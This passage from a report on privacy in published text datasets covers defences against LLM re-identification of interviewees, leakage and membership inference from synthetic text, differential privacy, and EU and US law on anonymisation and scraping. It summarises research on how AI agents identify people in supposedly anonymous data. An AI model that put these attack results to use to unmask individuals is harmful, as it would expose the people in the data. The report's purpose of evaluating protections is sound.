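The group that designed AURA also ran the test. The counts are small, so two identifications out of 53 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. But all 53 speakers were known to be identifiable, so the rates would be far lower across all 1,250 interviews.

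Wen and Li compared other defences on 143 of their invented interviews, chosen from those that at least one model had solved. Before any treatment, the 12 configurations identified 75.1% of the people on average. Masking with Presidio reduced this to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text reduced it to 45.9%. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find the passages attackers rely on. Deleting the passages it found reduced the average to 35.1% and changed only 2.64% of the characters.

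Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about equally well, at 34.2%. However, some models still named the right person, treating the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also mislead honest researchers, as random ages did in the hospital notes.

Averages make all these methods look more protective than they are, because a real attacker can try several models and needs only one to succeed. At least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews masked with Presidio. With false details, no configuration identified the speaker in only 44 of the 143 interviews.

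Rewriting has been least effective against the linking of conversations. Pham and colleagues tried two existing tools, one that gives every text the same formal style and one that replaces identifiers and removes quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither made much difference to the share of users linked to their accounts. The tools don't change what a conversation is about, and an attacker needs to link only one of a person's conversations to succeed.

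A publisher can test rewritten text only against the models that exist at the time, but anyone who keeps a copy can use later models to try to identify the people in it. In Wen and Li's comparison, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the 143 untreated interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1%.

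## Publishing synthetic text instead of real records

A rewritten interview still describes one real person, which synthetic text is meant to avoid. The publisher trains a language model on private records or prompts it with them, has it write new records, and releases only those. If Dana Whitlock's clinic did this with its patients' messages, researchers would get thousands of invented messages about appointments and prescriptions, in roughly the same proportions as the real ones. Ideally, none of them would reveal anything about a particular patient.

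### How invented records expose real people

*How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of the field by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a "common and dangerous misconception". A model that has memorised a patient's phone number can reproduce it in a synthetic message.

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, measured how often synthetic text leaks identifiers from the original records. They split each dataset at random into two halves, generated synthetic text from one half, and searched it for identifiers that occurred in only one original record. The other half served as a control, because a generator can also produce somebody's phone number by chance. After ordinary training on financial documents seeded with fictitious personal details, the synthetic text contained 492 identifiers from the training half and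 271 from the control half. About 271 of the 492 were therefore probably coincidences, which leaves roughly 220 leaks.

Having a model reword each record can also leak information from the originals. Amin and colleagues told Google's Gemini to leave out personal information and avoid copying sentences. Its rewordings of job postings still contained 116 identifiers from the originals, compared with five from a control half that it had not reworded. Two of the six datasets showed clear leaks of this kind. In a third, made up of readers' comments on *New York Times* articles, the reworded comments kept enough of their meaning to be traced. Given two unusual comments, only one of which Gemini had reworded, an attack based on meaning would pick out the reworded one 93% of the time.

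Revealing that someone's record was in a dataset can itself be harmful, for example if everyone in the dataset is an epilepsy patient. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted texts in a collection of film reviews and another of news articles, repeating each text 12 times, and trained a model on each collection to generate synthetic text. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text ranked a planted text above one left out of training 74% of the time for reviews and 68% for news, where guessing would give 50%. An attacker with access to the model itself did so 91% and 99% of the time. Withholding the model therefore makes the attack much less accurate, but the synthetic text alone still reveals some information about which texts were in the training data.

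Some publishers check that no synthetic record is too similar to a real one. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that this check is not a true privacy mechanism, because it involves no formal definition of privacy. A check for copied phrases could also miss a lot, as the reworded comments show.

### The formula for differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. A procedure satisfies it if

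P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D is the private dataset, and D′ is the same dataset without one record, say Dana's. M is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into synthetic text, including its random choices. S is any set of possible results, such as all the synthetic datasets that mention a programmer whose brother has epilepsy. P is the probability that M produces a result in S. e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the probabilities for D and D′ may be. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. The inequality must hold for every D, every record and every S, and also with D and D′ swapped.

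Suppose that without Dana's record, the synthetic text would mention such a programmer by coincidence in one run out of 10,000. The table shows what the formula allows once her record is included, ignoring δ. The last column assumes an attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana's record is in the data.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of the mention | Attacker's highest possible confidence that Dana is in the data |
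|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 10,000 | 88% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No limit | 99.995% |

These are upper limits that hold even if the attacker already knows every other record, and the real chances may be far lower. Publishers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure with δ equal to that value could publish one random record in full and still qualify as differentially private.

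Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε of 1 or less strong protection, up to 10 reasonable, and anything higher weak. The formula alone hardly justifies calling 10 "reasonable", since that value permits an attacker near certainty. The label depends on real attackers knowing much less than the formula allows for, so Ponomareva and colleagues also recommend testing the output for leaks.

Once a generator satisfies the formula, the publisher can produce any amount of text from it, and others can analyse that text however they like, without weakening the guarantee. Using the private records again for another release does weaken it.

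### A passage, a document or a person

The record that separates D from D′ is called the privacy unit. It can be a passage, a document or everything from one person, and the same ε gives a quite different guarantee in each case. If the unit is a message and Dana sent five, the guarantee for all five together is weaker. An ε of 1 becomes 5, which raises the factor in the formula from 2.7 to 148, and δ also grows.

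A publisher can protect people instead of individual messages by grouping the records by account and using only a few from each. The protection depends on how well accounts match people. If the publisher promises an ε of 1 for each account, someone with two accounts gets an ε of 2. Emails are harder still, because each one has a sender and at least one recipient, and the publisher has to count it toward the limit for every one of them.

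Even a perfect list of authors would leave out the people they write about. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, explain that differential privacy hides who contributed a record but not who the record is about. If 50 of Dana's colleagues mention her brother's epilepsy, a generator can learn this fact as a pattern across their records while still giving each colleague the promised protection.

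### Training a generator privately

In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each batch of examples. The gradient is a list of small adjustments, one for each parameter in the model. An unusual record can strongly influence these adjustments, so private training starts by limiting that influence with a step called clipping. The program computes a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and Dana's message produces a gradient of length 5, the program divides every number in it by 5. It leaves a gradient of length 0.8 unchanged.

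The program then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, divides by the batch size, and uses the result to adjust the model. Since Dana's message can change the total by at most 1, noise on that scale makes it hard to tell whether the message was included.

Each step adds some privacy loss, so the program also keeps a running total. The simplest method adds the ε values, so ten steps at an ε of 0.1 give a total of at most 1. Better methods give a smaller total over many steps, partly because each random batch leaves out most records. In practice, the developer chooses a final ε and calculates how much noise the planned number of steps requires.

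Private training needs so much data because of the noise. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, this adds up to a random push about 19,000 times as long as the limit. An average batch held 518,000 examples, which could together push up to 518,000 times the limit if they all pushed in the same direction. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would have been much larger than the examples' combined push.

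Accounting mistakes can weaken the guarantee without any visible sign. Many developers shuffle the data and process it in fixed batches, but calculate ε as if each example had entered each batch independently at random. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true ε can be up to four times the calculated value.

### Selecting from what a model already writes

A publisher that cannot train a model can use Private Evolution, which needs only ordinary access to an existing one. The publisher first asks the model for a pool of invented messages, using a prompt that contains nothing private. Software converts the invented and real messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. As *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes, each real message then counts as a vote for the invented one closest to it. The publisher adds noise to the vote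 counts, keeps the winners, asks the model for variations on them, and repeats the vote.

Dana's message changes one count by one vote in each round, so modest noise can hide the change. The model never receives her message. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this method for small datasets and for an ε below 1, where private training produces poor text.

The method is limited because voting can only pick from text the model has written. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of a first pool of pizza reviews when the private reviews are about Chinese and Japanese restaurants. Rewording the pizza reviews is unlikely to produce anything like the private ones. A publisher needs to know something about the private records to write a better first prompt, and that knowledge must come from a public source or a privacy-preserving calculation.

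Another method shows private records to the model in many parallel prompts and combines its predictions, with added noise, to choose each token. Every token uses up some of the privacy budget, so Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private records yield only about 25 texts of 200 tokens at an ε of 10. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) proposes a way around this limit. Sentences can't be averaged directly, so the method averages their embeddings, adds noise, and uses a purpose-built generator to turn the noisy averages back into text.

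### What privacy costs in quality

VaultGemma is the largest test so far of training a language model with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Google released the model but not the training data.

| Test, score in % | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
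| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is Google's ordinary model of the same size as VaultGemma, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much privacy reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in factual accuracy. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%.

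Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and the model never produced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model produced them at least occasionally.

The formal guarantee of ε = 2 applies only to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. For a person whose details fill five sequences, ε is 10. Google also included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit, which would raise ε to 14 for a short document included seven times. For people who appear on many web pages, the memorisation test is better evidence of protection than the formal guarantee.

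Amin and colleagues repeated their search for leaked identifiers using a generator trained with differential privacy, with an ε of 10 and each record as the unit of privacy. Each cell gives the matches with the training half, then with the control half.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 492 / 271 | 15 / 11 |
| Panorama | 39 / 16 | 1 / 2 |
| Panorama+ | 356 / 230 | 0 / 0 |

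With private training, the two halves no longer differ by more than chance would explain. This supports the view that an ε of 10 can protect people in practice, at least against the leaks these tests can detect. But matches with the control half, which were not leaks, also fell sharply. They arose partly because the ordinary generator had learned what identifiers in such documents look like, so the drop suggests that the private generator learned less about the records in general. That would be unsurprising for Panorama+, which has only about 4,000 records, since Ponomareva and colleagues advise using tens of thousands for private training.

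Synthetic texts are also limited in length. In most published work they are at most a few hundred tokens long, and private generators tend to produce shorter texts than the real ones.

### Redaction compared with differential privacy

In an early direct comparison of redaction and differential privacy, Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 on European human rights judgments in four ways and attacked each model. The differentially private versions used an ε of 8.

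| Result | No protection | Redaction | Private training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers recovered by sampling from the model | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Missing identifier chosen correctly from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Success at telling whether a sentence was in the data (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

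Redaction removed the identifiers but left sentences that an attacker could recognise as training data. Private training hid which sentences the model was trained on, but the model still output some identifiers, mostly ones that occurred many times in the data. Lukas and colleagues never saw a privately trained model output an identifier that occurred only once.

The zero leaks recorded for redaction are unrealistic for a real release. The researchers used the same software to redact the judgments and to decide what counted as an identifier, so any identifier it missed could not be counted as a leak. The detectors that publishers use would leave some names in the text, and private training would give those names some protection. A publisher that has the resources for both should redact the text before training privately on it.

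### Records with no real people behind them

A publisher can avoid using private records by generating synthetic ones. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, built 1.4 million records this way, including medical notes, legal papers and text messages. Their software picks a first name from a US government list and gives the person an age, an ethnicity and other attributes. A language model then invents an event in the person's life, chooses a type of document and writes it. A language model also compares the draft with up to three revisions, and the software accepts a revision only if it scores well enough on realism and difference from earlier records. The finished records include 55 million labels that mark personal details.

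The models that wrote these records were trained on real text, so they could have reproduced details about real people. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 search the web for 1,000 of the invented people, and it classified none of them as real. A smaller check of 100 found shared names but no true match. Zero matches in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about 4,000 records in the full collection, and a web search would miss people who have little presence online.

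Judges found 113 of 128 Privasis records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 texts written by people. As a group, however, the records do not reflect a real population. The software drew ages and incomes evenly, and 59% of the people are women. The medical records are also far more varied than real hospital notes, which are very repetitive. Kim and colleagues consider that variety a strength. It is one for training a detector, but it would mislead a researcher studying hospital notes.

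### When a substitute is good enough

The clearest success of synthetic text is in training detectors. A small model that Kim and colleagues trained on Privasis fully removed the requested details from 72.5% of test records, slightly more than the 70.3% for OpenAI's much larger o3. On a harder set, the small model succeeded on only 12.4% of records, and GPT-5 did little better. The same process produced the test and training records, which favours the small model, so a publisher should check it on real text.

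Private synthetic text also suits classification, such as sorting a clinic's messages into billing questions and appointment requests. The patterns that distinguish these categories recur in thousands of messages, so the generator can learn them without relying on any one patient's messages. Answering aggregate questions may not require publishing any text. Google, for example, had a model label transcripts from Android's Recorder app inside protected hardware and released only noisy counts of the labels.

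Synthetic text cannot replace the original files in an audit, because an auditor looking for a working password or a copied test question needs to find individual records, which differential privacy is designed to hide. An auditor can test the synthetic text for leaks, but only the publisher can compare it with the originals.

Synthetic text is also a poor fit for rare languages. Private Evolution needs a model that already writes the language well, and private training needs many records to outweigh the noise added for privacy. A language with little text usually lacks both. Replacing its few real documents with text from a weak model would also pass that model's mistakes on to any model trained on that text.

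Synthetic text is least useful for studying real users when the answer depends on a few unusual people. The 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released are too few for private training by Ponomareva and colleagues' guidelines, and much longer than the texts these methods handle well. Private Evolution could produce synthetic interviews, but they would contain only opinions that a model had generated, in proportions set by noisy votes, so the data would omit a scientist who used AI in a way nobody had anticipated.

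## When the law treats a dataset as anonymous and allows its release

A publisher that has redacted its records, rewritten them or replaced them with synthetic ones still has to work out whether the result is personal data. The EU's GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it does not restrict the publication of anonymous data. A publisher of personal data needs a legal ground for the release, and normally has to tell the people concerned about it and respond if they object.

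In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a dataset that includes names, email addresses or phone numbers is plainly personal data and needs no further analysis. Most of the datasets described so far are therefore personal data, including ROOTS, Dolma and FineWeb, which all keep people's names, and the raw corpus of The Stack v3. One identifiable person is enough to bring a whole dataset under the GDPR, unless the publisher handles that person's record separately.

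The difficult cases are interviews, chat logs and synthetic text without direct identifiers.

### When a person counts as identifiable

The EDPB uses "identify" to mean distinguishing someone from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them.

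The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. EU courts ask which means of identification somebody is "reasonably likely" to use. They disregard a method if it is impossible or illegal, or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. A publisher of interviews now has only a weak argument that identification takes disproportionate effort, since agents like Li's are quick and cheap to run. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time, money and labour needed. It also warns publishers against arguing that nobody would bother to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change.

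A method counts even if it succeeds against only one person in the dataset, as long as whoever uses it can tell which result to trust. In one of the draft's examples, someone estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right, but can only guess which one, so nobody is identified. The strongest agents Wen and Li tested would be harder to dismiss, because their high-confidence answers were usually correct.

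Whether data counts as anonymous also depends on who has it. *OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office about a scientist suspected of misusing a research grant. The release did not name her, but it gave her gender, nationality and father's occupation, the size of the grant and the location of the institution. The EU's Court of Justice overturned a ruling that this was not personal data. Press releases are meant for journalists, some of whom are skilled investigators, so the Court considered what those journalists could find out, not just what an average reader could. A dataset on a public website is available to the same journalists.

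*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned a disclosure to a single recipient. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the accounting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The Court accepted that such data can be personal for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. But it ruled that the SRB should have told the commenters who the recipient would be, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, and they were personal data in its hands at that time.

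A publisher therefore can't skip this notice just because the recipients will be unable to identify anyone. It also can't make data anonymous by handing it to a contractor, because the EDPB judges the data from the publisher's perspective for both parties when the recipient works on the publisher's instructions.

### The three criteria

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous. A dataset that meets all three is safely anonymous. If it fails any of them, it may still be anonymous, but the publisher has to investigate whether the failure would let someone single out a person.

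*No record isolation* means that no combination of details in the dataset is unique to one person. A record is everything in the dataset known to be about the same person, so a long record is more likely to be unique than a short one. Interviews will almost always fail this test, because no two people give the same answers throughout a 15-minute conversation.

*No linkage* means that nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey will probably meet this criterion if they come without demographic details, because nobody has recorded those opinions anywhere else. A scientist's description of a published experiment will not meet it, because readers can match the description to the publication.

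*No inference* means that nobody can use the dataset to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect them and that doesn't follow from general knowledge. Someone who reads that green is a popular colour might guess that Connor likes green, but they could guess the same about anybody. But suppose a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that it has six engineers, five of whom form one team and earn €480,000 together. Anyone who has both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

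To check whether an inference depends on someone's record, a publisher can produce the dataset with and without that record and see whether the inference works equally well both times. Differential privacy limits the difference between these two cases, so synthetic text generated with a small ε has a good claim to meet this criterion. Synthetic text without such a guarantee gets no general exemption. The EDPB notes that people may be able to draw conclusions about individuals from the correlations such text preserves.

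### One transcript, two releases

Suppose a university in the EU interviews 200 scientists about AI and removes their names from the transcripts. One of them, a soil scientist, mentions that she trained in Lyon, that she wrote her thesis on fungi in Alpine peat, and that she uses a chatbot even though her supervisor has banned them. The table shows how the test applies to two ways of releasing her transcript. In the second, an independent research team reads it on the university's computers, where they cannot copy files or search the web.

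| | Published to everyone | Given to one approved team |
|---|---|---|
| Whose abilities count | Anyone's, including colleagues, journalists and criminals | The team's, and those of anyone likely to obtain a leaked copy |
| No record isolation | Fails | Fails, because the text is the same |
| No linkage | Fails, because the thesis is online under her name | Fails if a team member could look up the thesis later |
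| No inference | Fails, because readers learn that she broke the ban | Fails if the team can link her to the thesis |
| Result | Personal data | Probably personal data until the university edits it |

The published transcript is personal data for both its readers and the university. Under the draft, data becomes personal for the sender too if they are likely to pass it to somebody who can identify the person it describes.

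The second release is easier to defend as anonymous, but that defence may still fail. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The institute lists everyone who might see the table, including hackers and people who receive it by accident. It concludes that none of them would know which patients are in the table, so none could match a row to a person. The soil scientist has less protection because her thesis is public. A team member could remember its topic and look it up at home.

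The university could change the topic to "a thesis in soil science" and leave out Lyon. That might make the transcript anonymous for the team, but it would protect her less in the public version, since her colleagues could read it and recognise her from the supervisor's ban. Restricting access therefore lets a publisher keep more detail in an anonymous file, but it does not make a file anonymous by itself. The university's own copy remains personal data for as long as the university keeps the names.

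Anonymous data can also become personal again if better tools make identification likely, and whoever holds it must comply with the GDPR from then on. The university can delete its own copy, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

The draft also advises publishers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in it can still be identified. Anthropic promises to publish only "de-identified responses" from its newer interviews, so under this advice it would have to show that strangers cannot work out who the participants are.

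### Why a contract counts for less than a law

Publishers often ask users to promise not to try to identify anyone. The Court of Justice has said that a method of identification may not count against a dataset's anonymity if the law prohibits that method. The EDPB says a contractual ban can add to technical protections but is not equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change the contract or ignore it.

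A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while a criminal law also applies to a stranger who downloads a copy of the dataset from a mirror. In 2018, for example, the United Kingdom made it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The law allows some defences, including one for research that tests how well the data is protected.

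A legal ban helps a publisher only if people are likely to obey it. The EDPB assumes that they will, but accepts evidence to the contrary, such as weak enforcement, large gains from breaking the law or earlier violations in similar situations. In its example, a media company wants to share data that is anonymous unless somebody combines it with files on the company's servers. Hacking the servers is illegal, but hackers outside the EU have broken into them before and the company's security is out of date. The company has to fix its security before it can treat the data as anonymous for those hackers.

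A promise not to re-identify anyone, made by ticking a box on a download page, therefore carries little weight. It carries more if the publisher checks who the users are, can see what they do with the data and can enforce the terms. Doing so depends on the access controls described in the next section.

### Grounds for publishing personal data

If a dataset does contain personal data, the publisher needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent can work for interviews, but a publisher cannot ask everyone named on a billion web pages. Private organisations that scrape the web usually rely on *legitimate interest* instead. A second EDPB draft adopted on the same day, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), explains how this applies to AI training.

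Legitimate interest has three conditions. The organisation or someone else must have a lawful interest in using the data, using personal data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it. The draft applies these conditions to scraping for AI training, but they come from the GDPR itself, so a publisher that relies on legitimate interest must also meet them for the release.

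Letting other people reproduce and audit a model is a plausible interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the publisher has to explain why a redacted version or restricted access would not be enough. It can fairly argue that removing every name from a web corpus would ruin much of the text. But it has no good reason to leave in somebody's working password, because researchers who study code can use an invented one.

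Safeguards can help with the third condition. The EDPB advises scrapers to consider synthetic data first, to avoid sites used mainly by children, and to respect objections to scraping, such as those in a site's robots.txt file, which states what automated visitors may collect. It also recommends filters that find personal data by its format. ROOTS and Dolma already use such filters, but SomaliWeb does not.

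Organisations must also tell people that their data has been collected. They can publish a general notice if contacting each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's examples, a developer that gathers up to 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers can rely on a public notice, but one that collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, has to write to them. As good practice, the notice should list the scraped pages in a searchable form and give the period of collection. Many open publishers are well placed to do this because their datasets already include the address of every page.

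### Health, religion and other special categories

The GDPR gives extra protection to several types of information, including health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process this information unless an additional exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. If Dana Whitlock writes on a public forum that her brother Jordan has epilepsy, the exception does not apply, because Jordan did not publish the information himself.

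Nobody can scrape millions of pages without collecting some of this information. The EDPB cites *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about Google Search. The Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google did not have to check every page before listing it. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning could cover sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident while collecting AI training data. The scraper would have to take measures to avoid collecting or disseminating such data.

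That condition suits a company that keeps its training data private much better than it suits a publisher, whose purpose is to distribute the dataset. Even if a publisher argues that it only has to keep out the sensitive parts, redaction tools still miss many of them, as the test by Vats and colleagues showed.

The GDPR gives researchers more freedom. They can generally reuse data collected for another purpose and can more easily rely on a public notice. EU or member state law can also permit research on special categories of data. Researchers must adopt safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where the research allows it. The EDPB adopted separate draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026.

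These rules protect research, but not everything a researcher publishes. A university that shares sensitive interviews with other research teams can say that everyone involved is doing research, but it can't say that about everyone who downloads the same files from a public website. The rules therefore favour restricted access over open publication for datasets with a lot of sensitive information.

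### Publishers that do not train models

The scraping draft covers only private organisations that scrape the web to develop generative AI or obtain a scraped dataset for that purpose. It does not address "data brokers", which it describes as bodies that scrape data and hold it for others without intending to train models themselves, although this group matters a great deal for open data.

The draft does not mention open datasets in this passage, but the description seems to fit some of their publishers. Common Crawl gives away copies of web pages, and a research group that publishes a corpus but never trains a model on it would be in the same position. By contrast, BigScience built ROOTS to train BLOOM, and BigCode trained models on The Stack. Two publishers could therefore release identical files and only one would have guidance on how to collect them, even though both releases would expose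 the same names.

Despite this omission from the guidance, a broker or publisher subject to the GDPR still needs a legal ground for scraping and publishing personal data. The draft says that an organisation that scrapes a dataset and a developer that later trains on it are in principle responsible only for their own use of the data, unless they made the decisions together. A publisher would therefore be responsible for making the data available, but not normally for what a downloader does with it.

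The guidelines still apply to developers who download a dataset instead of scraping the web, as the law firm Sidley points out in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean...* (2026). These developers need their own legal ground. The EDPB also recommends that they tell people how to contact whoever did the scraping. But a developer may not know much about what it has downloaded. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), an article in the *National Law Review*, welcomes the draft's frank acknowledgement that even the organisation that did the scraping may not know what it collected.

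In comments to the EDPB in October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, objected to the gap. EPIC argues that brokers build huge datasets from scraped pages and sell them for many purposes. If the guidelines leave brokers out, it says, nobody will apply the checks recommended before scraping, such as deciding what to collect and assessing the risks. This seems right, and the problem may be larger than EPIC suggests. EPIC describes the gap as covering datasets that were not originally intended for AI training, but under the draft's wording it also covers datasets made specifically for AI training, as long as the publisher leaves the training to others.

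EPIC also wants the EDPB to declare that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal, but the draft would let developers rely on legitimate interest if they meet the conditions. If regulators adopted EPIC's view, European developers could hardly use open datasets scraped from the web.

The EDPB accepted comments on the scraping draft until October 30, 2026. Both sets of guidelines are still drafts, so the final versions could close the gap. Even final guidelines only explain how regulators interpret the GDPR, and courts can interpret it differently.

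### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that one amendment would have established that information is not necessarily personal data just because somebody could use it to identify a person. That could have made it easier to treat interviews with coded names as anonymous. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected, and the member states refused to change the definition of personal data.

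The member states have been less consistent on AI training. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed a new article allowing companies to train on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. But on October 21 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this position would allow such training under the existing Article 6 and give people a right to object. The position also includes new rules on replacing identifiers with codes. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

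Critics had attacked the plan when it leaked. In *KI*, the privacy group noyb called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies.

The Council's position is not law, and the current GDPR applies until the Council and Parliament agree. The two decide on an equal footing, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* notes, and Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Rudl reported in October that one was due in February, but in December *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party.

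Even if the Council's position prevails, publishers of open datasets may gain little, because permission to train a model on personal data would not automatically cover publishing that data.

### Public information in US law

Unlike the GDPR, US state privacy laws mostly exempt information that is already public, and the exemption can be very broad. Hong and colleagues, who found résumés and identity documents in their audit of CommonPool, also analyzed this legal problem. They argue that lawmakers should rethink what counts as "publicly available" so that the exemption no longer allows AI developers to scrape the internet indiscriminately.

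The California Consumer Privacy Act has a broad exemption for publicly available information. It covers information from government records, information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public, and information disclosed by someone the person told, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. If Jordan told Dana about his epilepsy without asking her to keep it private, and she posted it on a forum, California might treat it as publicly available. In the EU it would be specially protected health data.

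The exemption does not cover everything in a scraped dataset. A stolen credit card number is not lawfully available just because somebody posted it. The CommonPool résumés are a less clear case. Most came from image servers that do not show who first put them online, so a business might struggle to explain why it believed the applicants had posted them. Many dataset publishers would never have to explain this, because the California law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, which excludes most universities and charities.

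The First Amendment is the main obstacle to narrowing the exemption. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech. A state that banned people from collecting or republishing facts from public web pages would have to defend the ban against that precedent. A narrow rule against publishing passport scans or working passwords would probably be easier to defend than a general limit on scraping. It would also do less harm to the journalists and researchers who rely on public information.

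US publishers may still have to comply with European law. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to others if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It may not cover a US university that posts a dataset for anyone to download, but it will cover a European company that downloads it to train a model.

### Publishing a summary instead of the data

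Several laws require AI developers to disclose some information about their training data, but far less than the data itself. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template asks them to list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The owner of a small website may therefore be unable to tell whether it was scraped, and nobody can use the summary to find out whether their name is in the data.

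California's training-data law requires developers of generative AI systems to give a high-level description of their training datasets and to state whether the datasets include personal information. The law uses the definition of personal information in the state's privacy act, which excludes publicly available information. A developer that trained on millions of names and email addresses from public web pages could therefore argue that its datasets include no personal information.

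The laws that require a summary of training data apply to companies that develop models. An organisation that only publishes a dataset generally does not have to write a summary, though it may have to notify people under the GDPR. A developer that publishes its complete dataset must still provide the description these laws require.

The GDPR allows organisations to process personal data when EU or national law obliges them to, but laws that require a summary of the training data do not oblige anyone to release the files. A publisher that wants to release personal data for the sake of openness therefore cannot rely on those laws, and has to justify the release under consent, legitimate interest or another legal ground.

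## Controlling who may obtain a dataset

A publisher that cannot anonymize its files can still limit who gets them and how recipients use them. The table lists the main forms of access from least to most restrictive.

| Form of access | What the user must do | What the publisher can check or enforce | Research it prevents or hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | The number of downloads | None |
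| Login and accepted terms | Create an account and click to agree | That an account agreed; the publisher can notify or block it | Very little |
| Approval by hand | Explain who they are and why they want the data | Whether the stated purpose is acceptable | Work outside the permitted purpose |
| Signed agreement with training and identity checks | Take a course, name a reference and sign | The user's identity and training, but not what happens after download | Open release of derived data and models; use of many outside AI services |
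| Secure environment | Pass similar checks, then work on the publisher's computers | Which accounts log in and which files leave | Work that needs the user's own hardware, software or private data |
| Search without download | Type a query | How much text each result shows and what it hides | Training models, running new detectors, most statistics on the whole dataset |

The order reflects how much control the publisher keeps over the files, not how difficult it is to get access. For example, anyone can use a public search tool, but a secure environment may be open only to people at recognised institutions.

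### Clicking to accept terms

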